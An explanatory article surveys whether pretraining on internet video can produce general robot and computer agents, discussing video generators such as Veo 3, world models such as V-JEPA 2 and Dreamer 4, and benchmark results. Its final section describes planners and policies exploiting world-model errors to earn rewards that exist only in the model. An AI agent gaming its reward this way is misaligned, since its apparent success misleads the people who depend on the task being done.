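# Can pretraining on internet video produce general agents, as pretraining on text produced language models?

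## What text pretraining achieved and what the same result from video would mean

Pretraining is the first and largest stage in training an AI model, and it uses broad data not collected for any one task. Developers built today's language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by pretraining them on text from the internet. Even before further training, such models could translate, summarise and answer questions. Researchers now ask whether pretraining on internet video could produce general agents in the same way. An agent is a system that takes actions, such as moving a robot's arm, steering a character in a game or clicking through a program on a screen.

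### Next-token prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining the model receives the beginning of a text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. The training program compares this prediction with the token that really followed, then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that the error shrinks. Nobody has to label anything, because the text already contains the answer. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, points out that a single passage yields many training examples, since the model can start from different portions of it. In symbols, a model of this kind breaks the probability of a text x into a chain of next-token predictions:

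p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × p(s₃ | s₁, s₂) × …

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the tokens in order, and the upright bar means "given".

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, offered an explanation in 2019 of why learning to continue a text could teach a model other skills. Web pages are full of tasks that people have carried out in writing, such as a French phrase with its English translation beside it. A model that can predict the English from the French is, in effect, translating. The group trained a model called GPT-2 on about 8 million web documents and then gave it passages with questions about them. It scored 55 out of 100 on a standard test of this skill, matching or beating three of four comparison systems, without using the more than 127,000 training examples that came with the test. Radford and colleagues described the AI systems of their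 day as "narrow experts" and wanted "competent generalists" instead.

GPT-3, the much larger successor, trained on about 300 billion tokens by Potter's account. Users could now give it a task through the prompt, the text they supply for the model to continue. *The Alignment Problem in Context* (2023) describes the usual method, few-shot prompting, in which the user writes out a few solved cases, such as English sentences with their French translations, and adds a new case for the model to complete. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it doesn't change the model's parameters. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* that it follows predictably from the training. Roughly, a training text tends to come from one source throughout, so the early tokens carry information about what kind of text it is, and a good predictor must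 use that information. How well a model does a task from the prompt then depends on the mix of tasks in its pretraining data. Their principles do not depend on the data being text, so a model that predicts video should also adapt to its prompt. That would improve its predictions of further video, but an agent would still need a way to turn predicted movements into actual ones.

The language-model products people use now required more than prompting a pretrained model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) attributes their broad abilities to next-token prediction followed by fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and reinforcement learning (in which a model tries things and receives a score). These later, smaller stages are called post-training, and they fit a pretrained model to a task, a body or a standard of conduct.

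### Observations, actions and policies

Suppose a woman is opening a jar of pickles. An observation is what she receives from the world at one moment, such as the sight of the jar and the feel of its lid. An action is what she does at one moment, such as turning her wrist. If the lid slips, that gives her a new observation, and she takes a new action by reaching for a cloth. Her policy is the rule that takes her from everything she has observed so far to what she does next. Zhu writes a policy as π(a | h, g), the probability of an action a given the history h and the task g.

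A woman is trying to open a jar while a friend films her on a phone. The friend then writes, "The lid wouldn't move, so she wrapped a cloth round it and twisted harder." The film holds hundreds of frames, which show the position of her fingers and the moment the lid gives way. The sentence leaves out almost all of this, but it states what she did and why. The words are also the writer's own actions, while the film shows the woman's actions only from outside.

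The most direct way to learn a policy is behavioural cloning: a model learns to predict the demonstrator's action from the demonstrator's situation. Given many recorded pairs, training looks for the parameters θ that make the recorded actions as probable as possible:

maximise Σ log π_θ(a | h, g)

This is very close to next-token prediction, with actions in place of tokens. Its known weaknesses are that the model has no built-in way to surpass the people it copies, and that small errors can accumulate once it acts on its own. It also needs action-labelled data, meaning recordings that include the demonstrator's actions as well as the visual scene. Robot engineers commonly get such data by teleoperation. As Potter describes, a person steers the robot through a task while the camera footage and the robot's state are recorded together.

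The film of the woman supplies only observations. A model trained on it can learn to predict the next frame from the frames so far, which Zhu treats as a distinct way of learning from passive data. The dispute over video is about how much of a policy the model learns this way and how hard it would be to add the rest.

*Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026) uses "pretraining" to mean training on any massive and diverse mixture of data, including human video, simulation and sensor readings from many robots. The mixture often includes robot actions. For example, RT-2, a Google DeepMind model that controls robot arms, learned from web data and robot manipulation data together. A robot model described as "pretrained" may therefore have learned from more than video, or from no video at all.

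### The kinds of video

*Video as the New Language for Real-World Decision Making* (Yang, Walker and colleagues, 2024) puts YouTube alone at more than ten thousand years of continuous viewing, or nearly 90 million hours. Most video on the internet, including cookery programmes, repair guides and holiday films, was made and edited for other people to watch. Editing can leave out routine actions that an agent would need to learn. In a cookery programme, for example, a jar is likely to be open already when the cook picks it up.

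Egocentric recordings, by contrast, are made to train machines. Somebody wears a head camera while working, and a company or laboratory collects the footage. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes a textile factory in Karur, in southern India, where staff hand out head cameras and smart glasses; a woman packing aprons learned from the reporter what the footage was for. *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026), a report for the Chinese site Huxiu, describes sewing workers who earn an extra 10 yuan an hour for wearing such a camera, and a plan by the retailer JD.com to gather 10 million hours within two years with up to 600,000 people. These recordings are also edited down. For the *HubEgo-100K* collection, Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues (2026) had 12,227 people record unscripted work, then used software to remove long stretches without visible hands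 and everything outside the named task.

Gameplay and screen recordings show a display but usually not the person using it. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) notes that most do not include the player's inputs, but some players overlay a picture of their controller with the pressed buttons lit up. Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* lists film editing, coding livestreams and game playthroughs among the material that has built up online over two decades. Actions are relatively easy to infer from these recordings. If a "K" appears in a document, somebody very probably pressed the K key.

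Strictly defined, "internet video" is footage that people published for their own reasons and for others to watch. This includes all edited internet video, as well as gameplay and screen recordings that people chose to upload. It excludes egocentric recordings commissioned for training, even if the collector later puts them online. The distinction matters because text pretraining used text that already existed, whereas commissioned video has to be paid for by the hour.

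In practice, datasets can mix these kinds of video. Deng and Zhou (2026) assembled the million hours of first-person and third-person video in *HumanNet* from web searches, existing datasets and their own recordings. Their survey of earlier collections includes HowTo100M, a set of instructional videos. The table compares some of these collections with DROID, a set of robot recordings that 50 people spent a year gathering.

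| Collection | Kind | Size | Actions stored? | Internet video in the strict sense? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HowTo100M | Edited, instructional | 1.22 million videos | No | Yes |
| NitroGen | Gameplay | 40,000 hours | Read from on-screen controllers | Yes |
| Standard Intelligence | Screen recordings | 11 million hours | Inferred by a model | Largely |
| HubEgo-100K, first release | Egocentric, commissioned | 10,124 hours | No, only head motion and written labels | No |
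| HumanNet | Mixed | 1 million hours | No, only estimated poses | In part |
| DROID | Robot teleoperation | 350 hours | Yes | No |

DROID is not unusually small. *HumanScale* (2026) puts all public robot data together at roughly 20,000 hours.

### What makes an agent general

McCarthy, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Generalist Robot Learning from Internet Video*, loosely define a generalist robot as one that can do a diverse range of everyday human tasks in unstructured real-world settings. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, give a stricter definition. An agent is general if, for every goal in a given set, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent, where δ is the permitted shortfall. Each goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals. For example, finding a jar, opening it and taking out a pickle is a goal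 with three sub-goals. If the best possible agent would succeed at this 90% of the time and δ is 0.2, a general agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

That definition requires breadth within only one environment, which is why Zhu defines the aim as good performance averaged over many environments as well as many tasks. The first definition also does not limit how much training the agent gets for each goal. A company could satisfy it by training a robot on teleoperated demonstrations of every goal on the list, and few people would call the result general in the way that language models are. Richens and colleagues themselves call the ability to perform novel tasks with minimal supervision a hallmark of human intelligence.

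An agent is general to the extent that it does many different tasks, does them in settings absent from its training, and needs little extra training for each new task. A robot that can open any jar, but only in one laboratory, lacks range in both tasks and settings. One that can learn any kitchen job after a month of teleoperation can do many tasks, but it needs more training for each new one than a language model does. An agent can also be general on screens but unable to work in a kitchen, so it makes sense to judge screen and physical tasks separately.

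### The strong, moderate and weak claims

The strong claim is that a model pretrained on video alone could act in many settings when prompted, which would match what GPT-2 and GPT-3 did with text. Yang and colleagues come closest to this claim in print, arguing that video generation will be to the physical world what language modelling is to the digital world. But even they allow for reinforcement learning and for extra modules that turn predicted frames into robot commands.

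Evidence for the strong claim would be a robot that opens a jar in an unfamiliar kitchen when given the words "open the jar" or a short clip of somebody doing it. It would have to do as well with zips, drawers and light switches, and its training could include no action-labelled data. Generating a convincing video of the task would not be enough, because the frames must still be converted into commands for the robot. The strong claim survives if fixed software can do this, say by moving the gripper to wherever the predicted hand goes, but not if the converter must first learn from thousands of hours of robot recordings.

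The moderate claim is that video pretraining supplies most of an agent's ability and a small amount of action-labelled data supplies the rest. *ZimaBlue* (2026), a paper on robot control, sets out a plan to learn from unlabelled video how scenes change, then align that knowledge with a robot's actions using a smaller labelled set. Standard Intelligence did something similar for computer use. Contractors labelled 40,000 hours of screen recordings with the actions taken, and the company trained a model on these to infer actions and used it to label another 11 million hours. The strongest evidence for the claim would be a skill that can only have come from the video. McCarthy and colleagues describe such a case, in which the robot data cover grasping and twisting, but the robot performs a whole task that appears only in the video.

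The weak claim is that video helps, but most of the ability must come from acting, whether through teleoperation or the robot's own trial and error. McCarthy and colleagues' formal goal in their survey is to get a better policy from video and robot data together than from robot data alone. That requires only the weak claim, though they hope for more. The weak claim would be supported if video gave a steady but limited gain and robots acquired new skills only as they practised more.

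The most common result in this field, that adding human video raised the success rate, is therefore compatible with both the moderate and the weak claim. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to vary the amounts of video and action-labelled data separately. If the moderate claim is right, performance should collapse without the video but fall only slightly when most of the action-labelled data is removed. If the weak claim is right, the opposite should happen. The source of the video also matters. A robot that learned mostly from commissioned egocentric recordings would be good evidence for the moderate claim about human video in general, but would leave open whether the video already on the internet would have been enough.

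## The case that video can do for action what text did for language

In their 2024 position paper, Yang and colleagues argue that video could do for physical tasks what text did for language. They give three reasons why language models became useful. Text can hold information on almost any subject in a single format. Generating text can handle tasks that once needed separate systems. Language models can also interact with people and software, and developers can use the results to improve the models' decisions.

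### A common format and a common objective

Their example of what words leave out is tying a knot, which is hard to teach without showing it. Video also records where objects are, how they move when they collide, and the small movements involved in assembling furniture. Yang and colleagues add that video implicitly captures forces such as friction, although a camera records only their visible effects.

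A common format would be especially useful in robotics. Each type of robot has its own sensors and commands, so recordings from one robot are of little use for training another. If engineers represent every task as a video of the task, a single model can in principle learn from all robots, and from people too. Yang and colleagues concede that most earlier work had trained a separate video model for each robot, which lost much of this benefit. They trained one model on pooled recordings from many robots and report that its videos looked realistic and showed the tasks completed.

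The common objective is prediction. A video model learns the probability of a sequence of frames x, given some condition c:

p(x | c), where x = (x₀, x₁, …, x_t)

The choice of c determines what the model is useful for. If c is a photograph of a kitchen and the words "open the jar", the model generates a video of somebody opening the jar, which can serve as a plan. If c is the current frame and a proposed action, the model predicts the next frame and so works as a world model, a kind of simulator in which an agent can try out actions before taking them.

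Generating video is also a way to answer questions about what to do. A person who asks how to make a paper aeroplane could get a video of hands folding one, perhaps starting from a photograph of their own desk. For a longer job, such as making sushi, a language model could list the steps and the video model could show each one. When Yang and colleagues tried some how-to questions in 2024, the generated frames showed hands at work but were too generic to answer the questions fully.

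Yang and colleagues suggest several components that could turn the frames into robot commands, including an inverse dynamics model, which infers the action that led from one frame to the next.

### Quantity, coverage and the record of scale

Yang and colleagues' estimate of the hours of video on YouTube is more than 4,000 times the total hours of public robot data given in *HumanScale*. Recording that much robot data at DROID's pace would take about 250,000 years. The comparison somewhat overstates video's advantage, because robot data includes the actions taken, which YouTube videos usually lack.

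One argument for video is its coverage, since people film themselves in far more places, and doing far more things, than any laboratory could arrange for a robot. But Yang and colleagues argue that while the text needed for a given task usually resembles something already on the internet, people upload videos that others will want to watch. Hours of footage of flowing water would help a model of fluids, but few people would watch them. Videos of a particular robot folding clothes are also unusual. Even plentiful footage can lack action labels. For example, one collection of over 300,000 hours of people playing Minecraft has none.

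Optimists also point to the history of language processing, where large models trained on web text have replaced most of the separate systems researchers used to build for each task. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, expect the same to happen in machine vision. They point out that GPT-3 was also well below specialised systems on many tasks at first. This is a good reason not to dismiss video models for being mediocre at many things. It is weaker evidence that they can learn to act, because web text already contained finished examples of language tasks, while most video contains no robot commands.

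### What Veo 3 can do from a prompt

Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested what Veo 3, Google's video generator, could do "zero-shot", meaning from an instruction alone, without examples or further training. They gave it an opening picture and a written prompt, and it generated an eight-second video. They made 12 attempts at each of 62 tasks and judged for themselves how many succeeded. They measured seven further tasks more systematically, which brought the total to 18,384 videos. The table gives Veo 3's success rates for some of the tasks closest to physical action.

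| What the video had to show | Success in 12 attempts |
|---|---|
| Two robot hands opening a jar | 100% |
| Two robot hands throwing and catching a ball | 100% |
| A person packing whatever fits into a backpack | 75% |
| A small robot driving to a blue area | 58% |
| Robot hands picking up a hammer as a person would | 50% |
| A person putting the toys, and nothing else, in a bucket | 33% |
| Each step of rolling a burrito | 25% |
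| A hand rotating two metal balls in its palm | 8% |

The range of tasks is impressive for a model that Google built to make video clips. The model also outlined objects, removed noise from photographs and solved mazes. It solved small mazes within ten attempts 78% of the time, compared with 14% for Veo 2, which Google had announced only five months earlier.

Veo 3 also failed at some tasks. It produced impossible rope movements when asked to show two ropes being tied together, the example Yang and colleagues had used to show the advantage of video over words. It couldn't show robot arms folding a T-shirt properly. It showed a golf ball being pushed through the neck of a vase that was too narrow for it, and it did not reliably move balls in the direction of arrows drawn on them.

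Some of the successes also count for less than they appear to. A video generator can easily make ten attempts at a task, but a robot that drops a glass can't try again. Results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, with the best wording beating the worst by 64 percentage points on one pattern-completion task. Google's system also uses a language model to rewrite prompts, and Wiedemer and colleagues think the language model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. However, they found that a language model on its own could not reliably solve the mazes, the symmetry puzzles or the robot-driving task from the picture.

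### Adapted video models against adapted language models

Acuaviva, Davtyan and colleagues compared the two kinds of pretraining more directly in *Rethinking Visual Intelligence* (2025), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They compared a video model of about 5 billion parameters with a language model of about 4 billion. They left both pretrained models unchanged and trained a small set of added parameters on each task. The video model received the puzzles as pictures, and the language model received them as text.

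On ARC-AGI, a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples, the video model solved 16.75% and the language model 8%. The video model also did better in four of five games, including Sudoku and Connect 4, but not in chess, probably because the internet has so much writing about chess. In route planning, it needed as little as a tenth of the training examples the language model needed. So the video model learned something about space in pretraining that carried over to unfamiliar problems.

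It doesn't follow that video models are better at puzzles in general. With one attempt per puzzle, the video model solved 12.5% of ARC-AGI, while two larger commercial language models of the time solved 21%. Every task was also laid out on a grid. Each training clip showed the question for the first half and then switched straight to the answer, so the model learned to produce solutions without showing how to reach them. A robot would need the steps in between.

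The optimists make different claims. Yang and colleagues lean towards the strong claim, but much of the robot work they describe fits the moderate one, since an inverse dynamics model has to learn from recordings that include actions. Wiedemer and colleagues make something like the strong claim about vision, where prompting would replace special training, but they make no such claim about action and did not test any robots. Acuaviva and colleagues found that a little training after video pretraining achieves a lot, which resembles the moderate claim. But they say only that such models may be useful in robotics, and that this still needs testing in realistic settings.

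### Right endings reached by wrong steps

Newer tests score the whole video, not just the last frame. In *Beyond the Last Frame*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) picked 50 tasks in which the process mattered, such as following a path. Veo 3.1 was right 66% of the time and OpenAI's Sora 2 70% when judged by the last frame, but 30% and 24% when judged by the whole video. In a maze, the line might cross a wall and still end at the exit. That hardly matters for a picture of the solved puzzle, but a robot would have to follow the line.

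Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) came to a similar view of Veo 3 in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* They found it promising at short, locally consistent movements but weak at long chains of cause and effect, and judged video models "not yet reliable" as reasoners on their own.

The most recent of these tests is *VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, August 2026), which used 27 tasks with realistic pictures and multiplied a score for reaching the goal by a score for obeying the rules on the way. The best model, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0, scored 51 out of 100, and Veo 3.1 scored 32. Both scored somewhat higher on the tasks that involved handling objects, at 56 and 42.5. He and colleagues kept a task only if at least one model had solved a trial version and at least one had failed, so the scores are useful for comparing models but don't estimate how many everyday tasks a model could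 manage.

Two further experiments by He and colleagues help explain the failures. The first described the solution in the prompt as explicitly as possible. Some models improved but still often failed to produce the whole sequence, so working out what to do was only part of the difficulty. The second examined how four open-source models arrive at a video, which they do by removing noise over many passes. Wiedemer and colleagues had compared frame-by-frame generation to the way language models reason step by step, but these models usually settled on a solution early and then refined its appearance. From one checkpoint to the next, a wrong solution became right less than 1% of the time.

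*A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) describes about a million computer-generated clips of puzzles. As a video model trained on more of them, it improved even on kinds of puzzle it had never seen, but its scores levelled off well below human performance. When He and colleagues tested the resulting model, its overall score had risen from 21.5 before the extra training to 41.2, but its score on the tasks that depended most on timing had fallen from 37 to 25.8. The clips were artificial puzzles used for training after pretraining, so we can't tell from this plateau where pretraining on more internet video would stop helping.

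### Carrying out what the video shows

The comparison with text depends on whether a robot can carry out the movements in a generated video. When a language model writes a correct French sentence, the translation is done, but after a video model generates a clip of robot hands opening a jar, a robot still has to open the real jar.

In *Dream.exe*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in simulation on 101 household tasks. They gave each video generator a picture of the scene and an instruction. Software then tracked the robot's gripper and the object through the generated video and estimated their distance from the camera. From this, it worked out a three-dimensional path and when to open and close the gripper. A simulated robot arm followed that path. As a check, the researchers also ran the software on videos of the tasks done correctly.

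| Source of the video | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Correct performance, exact distances supplied | 98.1% |
| Correct performance, distances estimated | 60.4% |
| Seedance 2.0 | 16.5% |
| Kling 3.0 | 14.6% |
| Veo 3.1 | 6.9% |
| Wan 2.2 | 4.4% |

The second row shows that the conversion itself causes many failures, mostly through errors in estimating distance. But correct videos led to success more than three times as often as the best generator's videos. On tasks with several stages, such as opening a drawer and then taking something out, only Kling 3.0 succeeded, in about 6% of cases.

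The result gives the strong claim some support. The commercial generators had no special training for these tasks, though they may have seen robot footage before, and the conversion software did not have to learn from recorded robot actions. Cosmos Policy, an NVIDIA model trained on robot data that outputs actions directly, completed only about 10% of the tasks. The video-based system did better but still failed five times out of six, so it is far from a general agent.

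Zhao and colleagues also found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how physically plausible AI judges found a model's videos and how often the robot succeeded. The model with the most plausible videos had the lowest success rate. *WorldReasonBench* (2026) reports a similar gap between videos that look right and videos that correctly predict what happens. A realistic generated video of a robot doing a task is therefore poor evidence that the robot could do it.

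Zhao and colleagues trained Wan 2.2 further on recordings of the simulated robot. Its videos looked more like robot footage, but its success rate stayed below 5%. *EVA* (2026) trained an inverse dynamics model on robot demonstrations, used it to infer the actions implied by generated videos, and trained the video model to avoid movements that the robot could not perform. Success rates rose in simulation and on a real two-armed robot. *Large Video Planner Enables Generalizable Robot Control* (2025) also shows real robots carrying out generated plans. EVA's improvement fits the moderate claim better than the strong one, because the correction came from a model trained on robots' recorded actions.

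## The case that video should teach how the world works, with actions added later

A video model can learn from video how the world behaves, for example that a lid has to turn before it lifts. The model then learns from a smaller set of robot recordings what the robot's commands do. The agent can use the resulting world model to plan, or practise a task inside it many times, rather than follow a generated video. Since the agent doesn't have to copy anyone, it could in principle find ways of doing things that no video shows.

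### LeCun's argument for predicting features

The best-known advocate of this approach is Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. He now runs AMI Labs, which is staking $1.03 billion on it, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun argues that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while driving software needs vastly more trials, because the teenager already has a world model. With such a model, someone who has never skidded can still predict what happens to a car that takes a bend too fast. Infants acquire much of this knowledge in their first months, mostly by watching. Acting is expensive and sometimes dangerous, so LeCun wants machines to learn as much as they can by observation too.

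LeCun's proposed agent chooses its actions in a cycle. One part proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the outcome, and another part scores how bad that outcome would be. The agent adjusts the sequence to lower the score, carries out the first action and starts again. Control engineers have worked this way since the 1950s. LeCun adds that the machine should learn the world model for itself, largely from observation.

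In slides for a Harvard talk, LeCun (2024) complained that language models mimic behaviour from their training data without knowing how the world works. He also listed mathematics and tool use among their weaknesses, and language models have since become very good at both. But his case for world models depends more on his claim, in the same slides, that most human knowledge is not verbal.

LeCun also objects to predicting pixels, as video generators do. No model can predict the exact position of every leaf on a windy day, and an agent rarely needs to know it. He proposes a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts features instead. Features are lists of numbers that summarise what a picture or clip contains. One encoder turns the part of a video that the model can see, x, into features s_x. Another turns the part to be predicted, y, into features s_y. Training then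 reduces the distance D between the true features and the predicted ones:

D(s_y, Pred(s_x, z))

The extra variable z represents what can't be predicted from x. Suppose x shows a car approaching a fork in the road. The features might include the car's position and speed but not the trees beside the road, and z would be 0 if the car goes left and 1 if it goes right.

If the encoders gave the same numbers for every video, the predictions would be perfect but useless, so the training also has to keep the features informative.

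### V-JEPA 2: choosing actions by search

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, tried the idea on a large scale at Meta, with LeCun among them. They pretrained an encoder on more than a million hours of video, almost all of it from YouTube, plus a million still images. Software selected the YouTube scenes that most resembled existing collections of human actions. The training program hid patches of each clip, and the model had to predict the features of the hidden patches:

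minimise ‖P(m, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁

E is the encoder, P the predictor, x the visible part of the clip, y the whole clip and m the positions of the hidden patches. The bars with subscript 1 mean the sum of absolute differences. Ē is a slowly changing average of recent versions of the encoder, which helps stop the features from becoming uninformative.

The pretrained model was good at anticipating what people would do. Assran and colleagues trained a small classifier on its features, then showed it kitchen footage that stopped one second before an action began. Its top five guesses included the right action 39.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for the best earlier system. But the pretrained model could not predict the effect of a command sent to a robot.

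To add actions, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on just under 62 hours of DROID, a collection of teleoperated robot recordings. Each action was seven numbers giving the change in the gripper's position, angle and opening from one frame to the next. They call the recordings "unlabeled" because the model received no information about which task the robot was doing or whether it succeeded, though the recordings did include the actions.

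To make the robot pick up a cup, the researchers gave it a photograph of the gripper holding the cup. The planner tried out 800 possible actions in the world model and compared the predicted features with those of the photograph. It then drew a new batch of actions similar to the best ones, and did this ten times in all. In symbols, it looked for the action a that would

minimise ‖P(a, s, z) − z_goal‖₁

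where s is the state of the gripper, z the features of the current view and z_goal those of the photograph. The robot carried out the chosen action, took a new picture and planned again. Each action took about 16 seconds to plan.

The table gives average success rates in two laboratories that do not appear in DROID, with ten trials of each task in each laboratory. Octo, the comparison system, learned by behavioural cloning, first from over a million robot recordings and then from all of DROID.

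| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a place | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and put it elsewhere | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and put it elsewhere | 10% | 65% |

This is a good result for so little robot data, but the tasks were simple. For the last two, the robot received two extra photographs of intermediate stages. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked. The comparison with Octo doesn't show how much the internet video contributed, because Octo differed in both its training data and how it chose actions.

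A second comparison bears on LeCun's objection to pixels. Assran and colleagues trained Cosmos, an NVIDIA video generator pretrained on 20 million hours of video, on DROID and used it for planning in the same way. It never picked up an object and put it elsewhere, while V-JEPA 2-AC did so in 80% of trials with a cup and 50% with a box in the same laboratory. But Cosmos needed four minutes per action, even though it tried only 80 possibilities at a time compared with 800 for V-JEPA 2-AC, so some of the advantage of features may come from speed rather than better predictions.

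### Dreamer 4: practising inside the model

Searching before every move is slow. A policy can instead practise inside the world model until it no longer needs to search. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) of Google DeepMind used this approach to train Dreamer 4, an agent for the computer game Minecraft. Their world model also predicts compressed features, but these must contain enough detail to reconstruct the picture, which is the requirement LeCun wanted to drop.

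The data came from 2,541 hours of play by contractors, with their keyboard and mouse actions recorded. To find out how many action labels a world model needs, Hafner and colleagues trained one on all the video but hid most of the actions. A placeholder replaced each hidden action, so the model's predictions had to cover everything the player might have done. They measured how closely its predictions matched real footage, on a scale where a model trained with no actions scores 0% and one trained with all of them scores 100%.

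| Hours with actions | Pixel accuracy (PSNR) | Structural similarity (SSIM) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 75% |
| 100 | 85% | 100% |

So the model could do without about 96% of the action labels and lose little accuracy. In a further test, Hafner and colleagues supplied actions only for the Overworld, the ordinary landscape of forests and oceans. The model had seen video of the game's other regions, the Nether and the End, but no actions from them. It still reached 76% and 80% on the two measures there, even though those regions look very different from the Overworld. An earlier model that had seen no video of the Nether made poor predictions there, so the unlabelled footage was useful.

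After pretraining the world model, Hafner and colleagues used behavioural cloning to give it an initial policy and trained it to predict rewards for 20 tasks, such as mining iron. The policy then practised inside the world model, which started from a moment in a real recording and generated what would follow as the policy chose actions. Training made actions more probable when their results were better than expected, and less probable when their results were worse. The policy never interacted with the real game during training.

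Hafner and colleagues then tested Dreamer 4 in 1,000 hour-long games where the goal was to get a diamond, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 got one in 0.7% of games. It made an iron pickaxe, which it needed to get the diamond, in 29% of games. A policy they built by training Google's Gemma 3 model to imitate the same recordings made the pickaxe in 11%. Dreamer 4 also did better with practice than when it only imitated the recordings, and it improved most on the hardest steps. This is direct evidence that practising in a learned model can make an agent better than imitating people does.

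The 100-hour test measured only predictions, and the agent that found diamonds had learned from all 2,541 hours of video with their actions. The two results therefore don't show that 100 hours of actions are enough to train such an agent. The unlabelled video in the test was also the contractors' own footage with the actions hidden. Internet video varies far more in its cameras, editing and subject matter, and Hafner and colleagues leave pretraining on it to future work.

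### Successors in 2026

Meta's follow-up to V-JEPA 2 used far more robot data. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, kept a newer version of the video encoder frozen and trained predictors of up to 8 billion parameters on 6,692 hours of recordings with actions, over 100 times as much as before. The recordings came from 12 kinds of robot. The prediction error L fell with the amount of computation C used in training according to

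L(C) = E + A·C^(α − γ ln C)

where E is the error that more computation cannot remove, and A, α and γ are constants. A curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters closely predicted the errors of the two larger ones. In simulation, skills appeared in order as computation increased: first moving the arm, then holding on to an object, going round an obstacle and finally pushing something to a target.

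On a real robot, the largest model grasped objects in 67% of trials, lifted them in 50%, and picked them up and put them elsewhere in 27%. Its pick-and-place rate is lower than V-JEPA 2-AC's, but it received only a photograph of the final result and had to work out the stages itself. π₀.₅, a robot model that follows written instructions, succeeded at pick-and-place in 53% of trials but never at lifting. Zholus and colleagues suspect that this is because the word "lift" is rare in DROID. A planner given a picture of the goal avoids that problem because it doesn't rely on written instructions.

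Other groups are changing how the agent uses its model. *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) trains one model both to propose actions and to check them by predicting their results. *H-JEPA* (2026) uses another of LeCun's ideas, a hierarchy of world models in which higher levels predict further ahead in less detail. For a journey to work, for example, the top level might plan how to get to the station while a lower level plans how to open the front door.

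PsiBorg, which Kazemian, Kotar and others describe in NeuroAI Lab's *Robot Capabilities as Probabilistic Inference over Next Token Prediction*, is the closest of these systems to a language model. It turns pictures, depth, motion, camera position and robot actions into tokens, and a single model learns to predict any of them from the others. What the model does then depends on the prompt. If o is the current view, g a picture of the goal, a the robot's next actions and Δt the time left until the goal, the three main uses are roughly:

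- progress tracking: p(Δt | o, g)
- control: p(a | o, g, Δt)
- simulation: p(next view | o, a)

To control a robot, PsiBorg first estimates the time left and then uses that estimate to predict the next actions. This works much better than predicting them from the goal picture alone. The method is closer to behavioural cloning than to planning, since the model predicts actions like those in its recordings. NeuroAI Lab's clips show the robot handling unfamiliar objects, but without success rates they are weak evidence of how reliable it is.

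### Why these systems support the moderate claim

All of these systems learned from some recordings that included actions, and for planning it is easy to see why. Ordinary video teaches a model what tends to happen next, whatever the person does. If x is the current view and x′ the next one, that probability is an average over the possible actions a:

p(x′ | x) = Σ p(x′ | x, a) × p(a | x)

Planning requires the first term inside the sum, which gives the result of a particular action, and the actions must be the robot's own commands. YouTube videos don't show which command moves a particular gripper 5 centimetres to the left. Even after its robot training, V-JEPA 2-AC made errors when the robot's base was out of view, because the picture then didn't show which direction was left for the arm. A model can learn its own codes for unrecorded actions, known as latent actions, but somebody still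 has to match the codes to real commands.

| System | Video without actions | Recordings with actions |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Over 1 million hours | Under 62 hours |
| Dreamer 4, prediction test | About 2,440 hours | 100 hours |
| Dreamer 4, diamond agent | None | 2,541 hours |
| RoboJEPA | Used to pretrain its encoder | 6,692 hours |
| PsiBorg | Internet and robot video | Recordings from one kind of two-armed robot |

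These systems are therefore not evidence for the strong claim. Vincent Sitzmann, whose group at MIT built Large Video Planner, makes the same point in Woods (2026), *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models*, when he says that "pixels don't control a robot". In the long term, he hopes for a pretrained model that could explore with an unfamiliar robot body and work out how it moves, but even that model would learn partly by acting.

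The first two rows fit the moderate claim well, but RoboJEPA fits it less neatly. Its predictors improved reliably with size on the newer video encoder but not on the original V-JEPA 2 encoder, so the quality of the video pretraining mattered. Yet it used 6,692 hours of robot data, which is not a small amount, since it equals about a third of *HumanScale*'s estimate for all public robot data. Zholus and colleagues also think they have nearly exhausted what can be learned from those recordings, and that further progress will probably need more varied robot data.

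### When planning exploits the model's mistakes

The main objection to planning is that it exploits errors in the world model. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that a gripper will hold a cup even if it closes a centimetre short of the rim. A policy that copies people may never try that grip, but a planner that compares 800 actions may well choose it, because the predicted result looks just like the goal. Comparing more actions can make this worse, since the planner has more chances to find one that works only in the model. Practice inside the model has the same weakness, because a policy can learn to earn rewards that exist only there.

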